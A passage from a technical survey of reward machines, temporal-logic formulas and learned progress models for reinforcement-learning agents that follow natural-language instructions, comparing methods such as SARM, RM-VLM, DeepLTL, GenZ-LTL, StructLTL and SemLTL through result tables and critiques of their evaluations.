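where P is the total share of the earlier stages, a is the share of stage k, and τ is the fraction of stage k that has elapsed. If flattening takes 40% of the time on average and folding 60%, a frame halfway through the folding gets 0.4 + 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.7, however long the flattening took.

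SARM has one network that predicts the stage and another that predicts τ. SARM also trains on sequences in which some frames run backwards, so it learns that progress can fall. In a test on 36 attempts by real robots, SARM correctly sorted 35 into successes, partial successes and failures. ReWiND, a similar model without stages, sorted 27 correctly and GVL sorted 11, although GVL had no training on this task. SARM can also help train robots by giving more weight to demonstrations that made progress. Robots trained this way folded a crumpled T-shirt in 67% of attempts, while robots that simply imitated all the demonstrations never succeeded.

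SARM needs new annotations for each task. Its successor, *SARM2* (Chen, Zheng and colleagues, 2026), replaces task-specific stages with 21 basic actions that recur across tasks, plus a category for everything else. One network recognises the current action, and its output determines which parts of a second network estimate progress. On ten tasks, the mean squared error of these estimates was 0.020, compared with 0.034 without action recognition. Two general-purpose reward models built on VLMs had errors four to six times as large as SARM2's on the five simpler tasks, mainly because they overestimated progress. With SARM2's rewards, a robot's success rate rose from 58% to 100% at folding shorts and from 50% to 90% at cleaning a whiteboard.

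Neither model was tested on an instruction whose order could vary. SARM's annotators discarded any demonstration that lacked the full sequence of stages, so the model learned one correct order for each task. SARM2's action categories don't show which step of an instruction the robot is on when the same action occurs twice, as in "touch the red block, then the blue block". Its progress network has to infer this from the first frame and six frames that cover about the last six seconds. If the robot touched the red block twenty seconds ago without moving it, none of these frames shows the touch.

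### Storing history in the model

A recurrent network has a longer memory. It keeps a vector that it updates at every step and uses for its next estimate, so the same image can have different values at different times. Ziakas and Russo (2025), in *VITA*, store the history in the network's parameters instead. Their model joins CLIP's vectors for the current image and the instruction into one vector zₜ, which passes through a small network with parameters θ. At each step, even after training is over, these parameters change slightly:

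θₜ = θₜ₋₁ − η∇ℓ(zₜ; θₜ₋₁).

Here ℓ is the small network's error in reconstructing one version of zₜ from another, ∇ℓ is the direction in which this error grows fastest, and η sets the size of the update. The update doesn't require a correct progress value. The updated network then produces the progress estimate. During the original training, the method adjusts both the starting parameters and the reconstruction task so that these updates improve the estimates.

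Ziakas and Russo tested the models on successful pick-and-place videos similar to the training data, using the same rank correlation as Ma and colleagues:

| Model | Memory | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|
| CLIP similarity | None | 0.038 |
| Network trained on CLIP's vectors | None | 0.251 |
| GVL | Sees all frames, shuffled | 0.269 |
| Recurrent network on CLIP's vectors | Stored vector | 0.773 |
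| VITA | Updated parameters | 0.782 |

Nearly all of the improvement comes from having a memory. VITA's unusual memory was only 0.009 better than an ordinary recurrent network, at least on familiar tasks.

However, a model could score a perfect 1 on this measure for a successful demonstration by ignoring the images and giving a higher number at each step. GVL can't do this because it isn't given the order of the frames, but a recurrent network or VITA could. Ziakas and Russo train on short, visually varied segments to discourage shortcuts, and test whether VITA can tell expert videos from others. Still, a high correlation on successful videos does not show that a model remembers whether the agent visited red before blue, which could be tested with pairs like paths A and B.

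A reward model can track progress more explicitly by storing the probability that each sub-goal is complete. Parac and Ardon mention one that does this with a Bayesian filter, which updates the probabilities after each observation. Their own method uses the same principle to maintain a belief over machine states.

### Learning prohibitions from text

A progress estimate is a poor fit for a "never" instruction, because an agent makes no progress by avoiding something, such as triangles. *From Text to Trajectory* (Dong, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) trains a separate model to predict, from a prohibition and the agent's history, whether the agent has broken the prohibition. The paper's examples include "Don't touch lava after you touch grass" and a game in which the player has 10 health points, loses 3 at each touch of lava and must not die.

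Both rules can be written as automata. The first rule is G(a → G ¬v), where a stands for grass and v for lava. The second needs five states, one each for 10, 7, 4 and 1 health points and one for death at the fourth touch. A translator would have to work out the arithmetic behind those states, while a learned model only needs examples of players who died.

Each of the model's training examples pairs a prohibition with a trajectory that ends when the agent violates it. One network turns the history up to each step t into a vector Hₜ, and another turns the prohibition into a vector L. Training moves L toward the vector for the final step and away from the vectors for earlier steps and for trajectories that obey the prohibition. A high similarity between L and Hₜ therefore means that the agent has just violated the prohibition. One trajectory can match several prohibitions, since an agent that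 touches lava after water violates both "do not touch lava" and "after stepping on water, do not touch lava".

A second component spreads the cost of a violation over the steps that led to it. Under the rule about grass and lava, stepping on grass isn't a violation, but it makes one possible. The component can assign a small cost to that step, so the agent doesn't have to learn only from the final touch of lava. The agent then maximises its reward while keeping its average cost below a limit.

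In a 2D grid and a 3D navigation task, agents trained this way broke the rules up to four times less often than agents trained with the true cost function, with similar rewards. The fourfold reduction was the best result, not the average. The learned cost probably did better because the true cost arrives only at the violation, whereas the learned cost also gives earlier warnings. The comparison is therefore stronger evidence for graded feedback than for learned detection. A cost computed from an automaton could also be spread over earlier steps, and might do just as well.

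With this method, nobody has to write a formula, but somebody must still determine which recorded trajectories break which rules, and when. A program that could do this for every rule would already contain the information in the formulas. People could label the recordings instead, but this would take much more work.

### Where the state machine returns

VICtoR and SARM have rebuilt much of a reward machine:

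| Reward machine | VICtoR | SARM |
|---|---|---|
| Propositions | Object states from a fixed list | None |
| Machine states | Stages written by GPT-4 | Stages marked by annotators |
| Next machine state | Determined by the current image | Predicted from the first and recent frames |
| Rewards | Completed motions, plus progress | Average share of time, plus progress |
| Rejecting state | None | None |

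VICtoR and SARM2 lose some of the advantages of learning directly. VICtoR again requires a translation step, although an easy one, since GPT-4 decomposed 48 of 50 test instructions correctly. Its vocabulary is also fixed, because the prompt lists the objects, their possible states and the available motions, and the system cannot handle a motion that it hasn't seen in training. SARM2 has a fixed vocabulary of 21 actions, though they cover more than 90% of the time in a collection of 100 tasks.

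The important difference is that a reward machine computes its next state from the previous one and the new labels, whereas VICtoR determines the stage afresh from each image. If VICtoR misclassifies a closed drawer as open, the next correct detection restores the right stage, but many reward machines would stay in the wrong state after such an error. VICtoR also has no rejecting state, so an agent that breaks a rule may lose some potential but gets it back once the objects return to their expected states.

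VITA and the model of Dong and colleagues keep a history without named states, so they could in principle track distinctions that nobody thought to list. But a user can't look up whether VITA treats the red object as visited, and a program has no formula from which to generate a trace for the user to judge. Finding out what such a model rewards requires running it on many episodes, including some with the right steps in the wrong order.

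## How much does explicit task structure help?

To set up a reward machine, somebody has to translate the instruction, check the translation and supply a detector for each proposition. This work might give the agent a more accurate reward, help it learn faster, or let a trained agent follow new instructions without more training. An experiment that gives good evidence for one of these benefits can still give none for the others.

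### More accurate rewards

The most direct comparison comes from Parac, Ardon and colleagues, who trained agents on twelve instructions in GeoGrid, the robot-arm scene and a 3D room where the agent sees only what is in front of it. The agents learned offline, from a fixed set of recordings, and the researchers compared four methods:

- The imitation agent had no reward and copied the recorded actions.
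- GVL had a VLM estimate progress on the whole instruction from shuffled frames.
- In success detection, the VLM judged whether the agent had completed the whole instruction, and only then did the agent earn a reward.
- RM-VLM asked the same VLM about single propositions and left the rest to a reward machine.

The table gives success rates, except for the endless task, where the score is the number of rounds completed divided by the number completed by an agent with a reward machine and perfect labels.

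| Task | Imitation | GVL | Success detection | RM-VLM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **GeoGrid** | | | | |
| Red, green, blue triangle in order | 0.22 | 0.31 | 0.14 | 1.00 |
| The same, repeatedly | 0.34 | 0.21 | 0.09 | 1.00 |
| All six objects, partly ordered | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.98 |
| Running example (red, blue, green, no triangles) | 0.10 | 0.09 | 0.15 | 0.95 |
| **Robot arm** | | | | |
| Open the drawer and window | 0.60 | 0.63 | 0.73 | 0.98 |
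| Close both and lock them | 0.09 | 0.10 | 0.09 | 0.53 |
| Put the cube in the drawer | 0.04 | 0.06 | 0.02 | 0.87 |
| Cube in drawer, window open | 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.00 | 0.73 |
| **3D room** | | | | |
| Red, green, blue box in order | 0.15 | 0.21 | 0.20 | 0.74 |
| All six objects, partly ordered | 0.25 | 0.15 | 0.25 | 0.74 |
| Red, blue, green ball, no boxes | 0.16 | 0.18 | 0.18 | 0.56 |
| A ball, a box, another ball | 0.37 | 0.38 | 0.44 | 0.93 |

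RM-VLM averaged 0.83 and the other three methods about 0.19 each. The two VLM rewards were no better on average than imitation, which used no reward. In GeoGrid and the 3D room, the agents trained on these VLM rewards had a recurrent network, so they could remember earlier steps. Their poor results there were more likely due to the reward than to a lack of memory.

Memory can't explain the whole advantage. One image is enough to see whether the cube is in the drawer, yet success detection reached only 0.02 on that task. A simpler version of the machine method, which treated every VLM label as correct, reached 0.84. Both rewards depend on much the same visual question, so part of the gap probably comes from how the researchers queried the VLM or used its answers.

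In the 3D room, perfect labels raised success on the task that forbids boxes only from 0.56 to 0.58. Most of the remaining failures there must come from learning the policy, which a better reward machine or detector would not fix.

### Is it the memory or the simpler questions?

A reward machine lets the VLM answer simpler questions and records which steps are done. Parac, Ardon and colleagues tested these two effects separately in GeoGrid, using 200 recordings of optimal paths for each test. The score was again the rank correlation between GVL's estimates and the true order of the frames.

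A simpler test used the instruction "reach a red object or a triangle", which requires no memory. When the VLM judged both alternatives at once, the correlation was 0.93. Judging them separately and taking the higher estimate gave 0.94, a difference small enough to be chance.

To test memory, they used "reach a triangle, then a circle":

| Method | Rank correlation |
|---|---|
| GVL on the ordinary images | 0.54 |
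| GVL on images in which visited objects turn yellow | 0.88 |
| GVL on each part separately, after splitting the episode at the triangle | 0.99 |

With the ordinary images, GVL can't distinguish an empty cell before the visit to the triangle from one after it. Yellow objects add this missing history to the image. The split provides it by using a detector to find the frame where the agent reaches the triangle, much as a reward machine would.

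Part of the rise to 0.99 follows from the split itself. If the two parts were equally long and every frame after the triangle ranked above every frame before it, the correlation would be 0.75 even with random order within each part. Knowing only which part each frame belongs to would therefore give a higher correlation than GVL's estimates did on the unsplit episode.

The test showed that memory improves progress estimates on correct episodes. It used only optimal paths, so it did not measure how well either method would penalise an agent that visited the circle first.

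Finer progress estimates added little once the reward machine was in place. Also rewarding the agent for getting closer to the next step, as estimated by GVL, raised success on one of the twelve tasks, left it unchanged on four and lowered it on seven, mostly by small amounts. By contrast, tracking progress within each motion helped VICtoR's robot arm a great deal. A likely reason for the difference is that VICtoR's agents had to discover each motion by trial and error, while the recordings here already contained many completed steps.

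### Faster learning

Creus Castanyer and colleagues tested whether reward machines written by GPT-4o could speed up learning when the environment gives a reward only at the end of a long task. Their agents received the machine's rewards in addition to the environment's reward for finishing.

The first tests were in MiniGrid, a family of grid worlds with keys, doors and several rooms. They compared DQN, a standard learning algorithm, with and without a reward machine. They also included DQN with a curiosity bonus, which rewards the agent for reaching situations it can't yet predict, and a language model that chose the actions itself. When the task was to fetch a key, open a door and reach a green square, the agent with the reward machine did best at every grid size, both on fixed maps and on maps that changed each episode.

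On three harder tasks, only the agent with the reward machine learned to succeed, and the others made no progress. In one of these tasks, the agent needs a key to open a door, behind which is the key to a second door. The successful agent's learning curve shows that it first learned to collect the machine's rewards for keys and doors. Its success rate on the whole task rose sharply only after it could do so reliably. A reward based on CLIP led to no progress on any of the tasks where the researchers tried it.

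In the Minecraft-like world, the environment rewards only the final diamond. PPO, another standard algorithm, learned almost nothing from this reward in ten million steps. With a reward machine that also rewarded wood, stone and iron, PPO learned to complete the whole sequence.

The results were less consistent in Meta-World, a set of robot-arm tasks such as placing a puck on a shelf. On most of the five tasks, agents succeeded more often with the reward machine than with the final reward alone, but the shelf task needed careful tuning of the learning algorithm. Adding a novelty bonus to the machine's rewards improved most results further, so the machine alone had not solved the exploration problem.

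The reward machine printed for Meta-World also has a loophole. Approaching an object earns 0.2, grasping it earns 0.4, and letting go subtracts 0.4 and returns the machine to its first state. An arm that repeats this cycle gains 0.2 each time without moving the object. The paper's argument that the extra rewards don't change the best policy depends on there being no such cycle.

In all of these tasks, success depends only on the final state, such as whether the agent is standing on the green square or holding the diamond. The environment enforces the order of the steps, because a locked door stays shut without a key. The experiments are therefore good evidence that intermediate rewards help an agent explore, but they don't test instructions like the running example, where the environment allows the wrong order and only the reward can enforce the right one.

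### Rewards or descriptions?

ARM-FM, the system behind these experiments, also gives the agent an embedding of the text that describes the current machine state. To see which part mattered, Creus Castanyer and colleagues trained a single agent on one, three, five or ten tasks at once in the grid world XLand-MiniGrid:

- With neither the machine's rewards nor the descriptions, the agent failed as the number of tasks grew.
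- With only the descriptions, it learned a little, but its performance fell quickly as tasks were added.
- With only the rewards, it could learn several tasks but struggled, because it didn't know which step it was on.
- With both, it still performed well on ten tasks.

The third agent received neither a text description nor any other information about the machine state, so from its point of view the same action in the same place could earn a reward at one time and nothing at another. An agent that received a task number and a state number instead of text would have shown how much of the improvement comes from knowing the current step and how much comes from similar descriptions having similar vectors.

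The descriptions have a clearer advantage when the task is new. The researchers trained an agent on two tasks and then gave it a machine for a third, whose steps resembled familiar ones. The agent solved the third task without further training. This demonstration used selected tasks, but other researchers have studied the same ability much more systematically with temporal logic.

### Following new formulas without retraining

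An agent that has learned one reward machine usually has to start again when the instruction changes. To avoid this, researchers train one policy on many random tasks and give it a description of the current task as an extra input. The hard part is finding a description that works for formulas the agent has never seen.

LTL2Action, from 2021, gives the policy the part of the formula that still has to be satisfied. After the agent in the running example has visited red, this is F(b ∧ F g) ∧ G ¬t. A graph neural network, which processes nodes and the links between them, reads the formula as a tree of operators and propositions. The agent earns a reward of 1 when nothing remains to be satisfied. On infinite traces, G ¬t always remains, so LTL2Action can't handle the running example in this form. It needs a version in which the ban ends at green:

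¬t U (r ∧ (¬t U (b ∧ (¬t U (g ∧ ¬t))))).

DeepLTL (2025) first converts the formula to an automaton, then searches for paths that would satisfy the formula. It describes each path as a sequence of things to reach and avoid. For the running example, the sequence is to reach red, then blue, then green, avoiding triangles at each step. If there are several paths, a second network estimates which one the agent is most likely to complete. DeepLTL also handles endless tasks, because a path can end in a loop.

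*One Subgoal at a Time* (Guo, Işık and colleagues, 2025) goes further than DeepLTL by giving the policy only the current step. Its system, GenZ-LTL, turns every formula into a series of tasks of the form "reach this, avoid that", so the policy never has to handle an unfamiliar sequence.

GenZ-LTL simplifies the agent's observations. In ZoneEnv, a simulated robot moves among coloured zones and has a separate distance sensor for each colour. If the current step is "reach blue, avoid magenta and yellow", the policy receives the blue reading and a combined reading of the distance to the nearer of magenta and yellow in each direction. The policy receives no colour names, so it can apply what it learned about one pair of colours to any other.

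It also treats "avoid" as a constraint rather than a loss of reward. A separate network estimates the worst violation the agent will encounter under its current policy. Training maximises the reward while pushing this estimate down to a safe level, using a penalty weight that can vary by state. This is a learned version of the constrained decision process, so it reduces violations but can't rule them out.

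Guo and colleagues compared the systems on formulas not used to train any of them, in ZoneEnv and in LetterWorld, a 7 × 7 grid with twelve letters. One of the shorter instructions is "reach blue while avoiding magenta and yellow, then go to green". Each cell gives the percentage of episodes that satisfied the formula, followed by the percentage that violated it. In the remaining episodes, the agent ran out of time.

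| Formulas | LTL2Action | DeepLTL | GenZ-LTL |
|---|---|---|---|
| LetterWorld, from earlier work | 62 / 7 | 87 / 0 | 98 / 0 |
| LetterWorld, more complex | 24 / 20 | 76 / 1 | 95 / 0 |
| ZoneEnv, from earlier work | 57 / 17 | 91 / 4 | 99 / 1 |
| ZoneEnv, more complex | 12 / 17 | 87 / 3 | 98 / 1 |

On the more complex formulas, most of DeepLTL's failures were unfinished tasks, not violations. The difference in safety is clearer on endless tasks. In one, the robot had to keep visiting the blue and green zones without ever entering yellow or magenta, in episodes ten times as long as those in training. DeepLTL entered a forbidden zone in 39% of episodes and GenZ-LTL in 7%. GenZ-LTL also made more rounds of the blue and green zones, about 55 against DeepLTL's 30.

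GenZ-LTL can also abandon a step and switch to another option if the step takes much longer than any step took at the end of training. In one test, the robot had to reach either magenta or a place that was both blue and green, but the blue and green zones didn't overlap. The other systems often got stuck on the impossible option.

### Is it enough to know the next step?

An agent that is given only its next step can make a choice that rules out a later one. *Semantically Labelled Automata for Multi-Task Reinforcement Learning with LTL Instructions* (Abate, De Giacomo and colleagues, 2026) gives a simple example. An agent has to fetch a parcel and then a specified tool, either a hammer or a wrench. Two rooms each contain a parcel and one of the tools, and the conveyor belts into the rooms run one way. If the agent is told only to fetch a parcel, it has no basis for choosing the right room,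 so it can't succeed more than half the time when both tools are equally likely.

In *Zero-Shot Instruction Following in RL via Structured LTL Representations*, Jackermeier, Giuri and colleagues (2026) tested GenZ-LTL in a version of ZoneEnv with a similar trap. Once the robot has set foot in a purple zone, it finds no more green zones until the next episode. The table gives the range of success rates for two groups of tasks and includes the researchers' own system, StructLTL.

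| Tasks | DeepLTL | GenZ-LTL | StructLTL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five ordinary tasks | 85–96% | 92–100% | 93–99% |
| Three tasks that need foresight | 78–89% | 49–65% | 92–94% |

GenZ-LTL matched StructLTL on the ordinary tasks and usually finished them in fewer steps, but it fell well below DeepLTL on the other three tasks. The claim that agents do better with one subgoal at a time therefore holds only where the way an agent completes one step doesn't affect the next. HRM, the option-based method for reward machines, has the same weakness.

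GenZ-LTL also depends on simplified sensor readings, which someone has to design for each environment. Jackermeier and colleagues could not apply this simplification in a simulated warehouse, where the agent carries crates and vases between regions and several propositions are often true at once, so they tested GenZ-LTL without it. In one task, the agent had to pick up a crate and not put it down before reaching region B. This version of GenZ-LTL succeeded in 6% of episodes, DeepLTL in 67% and StructLTL in 95%.

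StructLTL does well in the warehouse because of how it describes each step. DeepLTL lists every combination of propositions that would complete the step. With four propositions a, b, c and d, the list might be {a}, {a, b}, {a, d} and {a, b, d}. StructLTL replaces this list with the shortest equivalent formula, a ∧ ¬c. Its network processes the parts of the formula separately and then combines them, so it can reuse what it has learned about a in other formulas. StructLTL also takes later steps into account, weighting nearer ones more heavily.

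To test this, the researchers trained agents on conditions that joined at most two propositions, then gave them conditions with three. StructLTL succeeded in 77% to 97% of episodes on six such tasks. DeepLTL succeeded in 70% to 78% on three of them and only 4% to 12% on the other three. But the structured description isn't always better. On one of the ordinary warehouse tasks, StructLTL reached 80%, DeepLTL reached 88%, and GenZ-LTL reached 93% even without its simplified readings.

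### Very large automata

DeepLTL has to build the whole automaton and list its paths before the agent can act, which becomes impractical for large formulas. Abate and colleagues' SemLTL avoids this by building each automaton state only when the agent needs it. Each state is labeled with formulas that describe what remains to be done, and SemLTL computes a fixed set of numbers from that label.

One of these numbers measures how close a formula is to being satisfied. The method replaces each temporal part with a true-or-false variable and finds the share of combinations that make the whole formula true. For "visit red, and eventually stay on yellow for good", written F r ∧ F G y, both parts must be true, so the share is 0.25. After the agent visits red, only F G y remains and the share is 0.5. The policy receives the change for each possible event, here +0.25 for red and 0 for yellow, which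 indicates that red is useful now.

This measure is crude because it ignores the connection between a formula's parts, so the impossible formula F r ∧ G ¬r also gets 0.25. It also covers only the next event, so SemLTL adds numbers that indicate which propositions will matter afterwards. In the conveyor example, the agent succeeded half the time without these numbers and learned the best policy with them.

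| Task set | Average automaton states | LTL2Action | DeepLTL | SemLTL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LetterWorld, small | 9 | 67% | 98% | 98% |
| LetterWorld, large | 1,072 | 12% | no action within 10 minutes | 91% |
| ZoneEnv, small | 9 | 52% | 93% | 92% |
| ZoneEnv, medium | 83 | 66% | 98% | 93% |
| ZoneEnv, large | 1,162 | 39% | no action within 10 minutes | 79% |

SemLTL built only about seven states per episode on the large tasks, but DeepLTL matched or slightly beat it on the small and medium tasks in the table. On endless tasks, SemLTL had the higher average score in every set where DeepLTL could finish its search. The running example has five states, while the large tasks offer six or eight alternative routes, each with four steps and something to avoid. Few people would give a robot an instruction like that in one sentence, so SemLTL's advantage matters more for specifications that a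 program generates.

### Are the comparisons fair?

The reward machines in RM-VLM's success table came from experts, so the table leaves out errors in translating instructions into machines. Those errors would make little difference on these twelve instructions, because the language model's machines were right in 114 of 120 runs. Even if the other six all failed completely, the average success rate would fall only from 0.83 to about 0.79.

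Harder instructions would lower the success rate much more. Claude Opus 4.7 correctly translated 48.4% of the complex robot instructions in the benchmark by Bayat and colleagues. If a policy then satisfied 98% of the formulas it received, as GenZ-LTL did on the more complex ZoneEnv tasks, the combined system would follow only about 47% of such instructions, not counting cases in which a wrong formula happens to produce the right behaviour. The experiments with LTL2Action and its successors start from correct formulas and correct labels, so their success rates are upper limits for an agent that starts from English instructions and camera images.

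The choice of tasks also favours reward machines. Each of the twelve instructions breaks down into a few propositions and a small automaton, and the studies of new formulas use only formulas. In GeoGrid and the 3D room, the researchers also used the machines to collect the recordings, in which the agent usually moved towards an object that would advance one of the tasks. All four methods learned from the same recordings, but a reward that can pick out the right steps benefits more when those steps are common.

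An older result shows how much the choice of test commands can affect a comparison between methods. In 2023, Liu and colleagues reported that Lang2LTL handled 52 commands correctly on a real robot, while Code as Policies, which writes a Python program, handled 23 of them. The 52 apparently exclude commands on which Lang2LTL failed, such as the one to visit the counter at least six times. Language models have also become far better at writing code since then, so the result has only historical interest.

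The baselines usually had less information as well. ARM-FM's agents received rewards for keys and doors, while the agents they beat received a reward only at the end. In some tasks, a person had also improved the rewards in the reward machine. ARM-FM removed Meta-World's detailed hand-written rewards and did not compare its reward machine with them. In RM-VLM's comparison, GVL and the success detector had to judge the whole command at once.

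A better baseline would know the steps but have no automaton. *Progress Reward Model for Reinforcement Learning via Large Language Models* (2026) describes one candidate, which divides a task into short subtasks and has a language model write a reward function for each. A VLM could also check the steps one by one while an ordinary program keeps count. For "red, then blue, then green", such a program is effectively a reward machine, so there is no reason to expect different results. The automaton should matter more for instructions that a simple checklist can't represent, such as visiting six objects in a partly fixed order.

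Evaluations of policies that follow new instructions lack a baseline that reads the English sentence. *Temporal Logic Guided Universal Task Representations for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) includes an agent that never sees the formula, which averaged −0.23 on one set of tasks, compared with 0.91 for LTL2Action. This confirms that an agent has to know its task, but not that a formula describes the task better than the original sentence does.

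Small samples are a problem mainly when the differences between methods are small. Creus Castanyer and colleagues trained three agents per method, each from a different random start. Three other groups trained five (Parac, Ardon and colleagues; Guo and colleagues; Abate and colleagues), and Jackermeier and colleagues trained ten. A gap as large as the one between 0.95 and 0.15 on the running example is very unlikely to be due to chance. But even with ten agents, the 95% confidence interval for DeepLTL on one warehouse task runs from 34% to 81%, which is too wide to rank it against a similar system.

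Most of the environments are also small. GeoGrid has 64 cells and ten fixed layouts, and ZoneEnv normally has four colours. *Jaxolotl* (2026), a benchmark suite for policies that follow LTL formulas, puts several of these systems in a common framework, which should make them easier to compare.

A fair test of the whole approach would collect instructions from people who have never seen the list of propositions. Every method would receive the same sentences, recordings and training time, and one baseline would check the steps without an automaton. A translator would produce the reward machines, and nobody would correct its mistakes. People would judge whether the agent did what the speaker asked in each episode, because a score computed from the formula can't show whether the formula is wrong.

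## Which instructions do not fit a formula or a reward machine?

A reward machine has a fixed number of states, and each of its propositions is either true or false at every step. An instruction may not fit because it requires unlimited memory, because the machine would be too large to use, or because it uses words that are not clearly true or false in some situations. Researchers have extended reward machines to cover more instructions, but each extension has a drawback.

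### Counting without a limit

If the labelling function marks each arrival at a store, "go to the store at least twice" needs only one more machine state than "go to the store". *Specification Patterns for Robotic Missions* (Menghi, Tsigkanos and colleagues, 2019) gives LTL formulas for visiting a place at least, at most or exactly three times. But the "at least" formula, F(s ∧ X F(s ∧ X F s)), counts time steps in the store rather than separate visits, so a robot that stands there for three steps satisfies it.

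No reward machine can express "pick up as many boxes as balls" if the supply of objects has no limit. If the agent begins by picking up anywhere from 0 to 100 boxes, there are 101 possible counts, so a machine with 100 states must reach the same state for at least two of them, say 40 and 70. If the agent then picks up 40 balls, the machine again reaches the same state in both cases, so it accepts both or rejects both, although only the agent with 40 boxes has followed the instruction. The same argument works for any fixed number of states. No LTLf formula can express the instruction either, because every such formula compiles to a finite automaton.

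Reward machines cannot capture counting only when the counts can grow without limit. Parac and Ardon list counting in general among the things that reward machines cannot capture, but their 3D room contains three boxes and three balls, so the difference between the two counts stays between −3 and 3, and seven states are enough to track it.

Reward machines can express some instructions that LTL formulas cannot. A machine can track "press the switch an even number of times" by alternating between two states with each press, but no LTL formula has this meaning. A system that translates English into LTL before it builds the machine therefore cannot represent such instructions.

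*FORM* (Ardon, Parac and colleagues, 2025) cites a design by Bester and colleagues that adds counter variables to a reward machine. A single counter that goes up for each box and down for each ball would solve the problem above, but the agent may then reach counter values that never occurred in training. The designer also loses some exact checks, because no program can decide in every case whether two machines with two counters each accept the same traces.

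### Machines that are too large

A reward machine for visiting the six GeoGrid objects needs 64 states if any order is allowed, but only ten if the colour order is required. Without a required order, each additional object doubles the number of states. If a robot has to check 20 rooms in any order, the machine needs 2²⁰ states, about a million, compared with 21 for a fixed order. The formula stays short, but CRM updates an estimate for every machine state, so it would make about a million updates after each move.

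Ardon and colleagues use first-order reward machines (FORMs) to reduce the number of states. Transitions in a FORM can refer to "all" or "any" objects of a kind. Their grid world has numbered checkpoints in several colours, and one task is to visit all the yellow checkpoints, then any blue one, and then the goal. An ordinary machine needs a separate path for each order in which the yellow checkpoints can be visited. A FORM needs a single transition with the condition ∀X yellow(X), "every yellow checkpoint", followed by one with ∃X blue(X), "some blue checkpoint".

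To evaluate "every", the FORM keeps a list of everything the agent has observed since it entered the current machine state, and clears the list at the next transition. The agent also receives a yes-or-no indicator for each yellow checkpoint, because its other inputs don't show which ones remain. With six yellow checkpoints, these indicators have 64 possible combinations, as many as the states they replace, so the agent has just as much to keep track of even though the machine is smaller.

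The smaller machine is still easier to learn and reuse. On a four-stage task (any blue checkpoint, all the yellow ones, checkpoint 7, then the goal), a program that learns ordinary reward machines from the agent's experience ran out of time, while the FORM version found the right machine. Ardon and colleagues also reused a machine learned with two yellow checkpoints in grids with four and six. They retrained only the policy for visiting the yellow checkpoints, and the agent learned much faster than from scratch. On a task where both kinds of machine had the same number of states, the two methods did about equally well.

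"All" covers only the objects the system knows about. A robot told to put away all the toys could finish with one still under the sofa if it had never seen that toy. The quantifiers also apply to only one property at a time, so "every dirty window" would need its own predicate instead of a combination of "dirty" and "window". A FORM still needs a labelling function, and the researchers tested it only in this small grid world.

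### How gentle is "gently"?

A designer could define "gently" as a grip of less than 5 newtons and have the labelling function output a label when the robot exceeds this. Krug and Neider (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning with Symbolic Reward Machines*, instead write such limits into the machine's transitions as numerical conditions on the environment's state, such as 2 ≤ x < 3, so nobody has to write a labelling function.

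Their method can also learn the limits. It starts with a one-state machine and compares the machine's rewards with those from the environment. When they differ, it stores the episode, and a solver looks for the smallest machine that fits all the stored episodes, including the numbers in its conditions. In discrete and continuous environments, the new methods outperformed ordinary reinforcement learning and matched existing methods for reward machines.

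For "gently", the limit therefore comes from the environment's reward, not from the word. If a grip of 3 newtons earned a reward and one of 8 newtons did not, any limit in between fits the data. The method also needs numbers that are meaningful on their own, such as a position or a force. A camera image consists of thousands of pixel values, and setting a range for each pixel is a poor way to recognise a cup.

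Numerical conditions can sometimes replace memory. If the environment's state includes the total numbers of boxes (x) and balls (y), a reward machine can use the condition x = y to express "as many boxes as balls" without extra states.

### What is a preference worth?

A formula cannot easily express "preferably" because it only separates acceptable traces from unacceptable ones. Under the instruction "Deliver the parcel, preferably through the garden", any route is acceptable, but a route through the garden is better. A reward machine can express this by giving a reward of 1 for any other delivery and 1.1 for a delivery through the garden. At a discount factor of 0.99, the agent will then accept up to nine extra steps to go through the garden. With a reward of 1.5, it will accept up to forty. The machine's author has to choose the size of this reward, even though the speaker may not have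 had a specific trade-off in mind.

Other preferences concern the way an agent divides up its work. Qian, Diaz and colleagues (2026), in *Hierarchical Reward Design from Language*, consider agents that choose from a list of subtasks, such as "pick up an egg", and then carry out each one in many small steps. They use two rewards:

- The high-level reward r_H(o⁻, s, o) depends on the previous subtask o⁻, the current state s and the next subtask o.
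- The low-level reward r_L(s, o, a) depends on the state, the current subtask and the action a.

They prove that this pair can express strictly more than a single "flat" reward r(s, a). Every flat reward is a special case of the pair, so it is enough to find preferences that a flat reward cannot express. Suppose the agent should always deliver a different kind of item from the last one, and one apple and one egg are already in the sink. If the apple arrived last, the agent should fetch an egg, and if the egg arrived last, it should fetch an apple. The state is the same in both cases, so a flat reward can't distinguish them. An instruction to avoid a stool only on the way to fetch an egg causes a similar problem, because the state doesn't show what the agent is going to fetch.

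The proof compares hierarchical rewards with flat ones, not with reward machines. The high-level reward includes only one previous subtask. In the running example (red, then blue, then green, and never a triangle), it could reward going to green straight after blue, but it couldn't depend on whether the agent had visited red before that. A reward machine can store the whole sequence, but its labelling function normally takes its input from the environment, so a designer would have to add the agent's current subtask as a proposition to express the rule about the stool.

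In the experiments, GPT-4o wrote 24 rewards of each kind for each of three simulated environments. The table shows how often the trained agents fully followed the preference about subtasks. It includes only rewards whose trained agent completed the task.

| Environment | Preference | Flat | Hierarchical |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rescue mission | Deliver all supplies of one type before starting on another | 12.5% | 76.9% |
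| Household kitchen | Deliver a different kind of item each time | 0% | 87.5% |
| Salad preparation | Chop the ingredients in a given order | 10.0% | 92.9% |

Thirty people also watched videos of agents in the rescue and salad environments and rated from 1 to 5 how well the agents followed the instructions. For these preferences, the hierarchical agents scored 4.76 in the rescue environment and 4.47 in the salad environment, while the flat agents scored 2.42 and 1.70.

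A flat reward could in principle express the chopping order, but only one of GPT-4o's flat rewards did so correctly. Referring to a subtask called "chop onion" is simpler than working out from coordinates what the agent is chopping. The comparison is less informative for the other two preferences, because the prompts prohibited global variables and GPT-4o's flat rewards therefore could not store the last delivery. A short program with that memory, in effect a small reward machine, might have done much better.

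Hierarchical rewards also require more preparation, because somebody has to supply the list of subtasks, a reward for completing each one and a reward for the whole task. In the experiments, the prompts kept preferences about the choice of subtask separate from preferences about how to carry it out, which a person giving an instruction might not do.

### Leaving the vague words to a detector

Another way to handle vague language is to keep the formula and make its propositions vague. For "don't vacuum while the room seems busy", the formula is G(q → ¬v), where q means that the room seems busy and v means that the robot is vacuuming. A VLM then evaluates q for each image, using the question "Does the room seem busy?" Parac and Ardon's RM-VLM already uses English questions like this, although its questions have definite answers.

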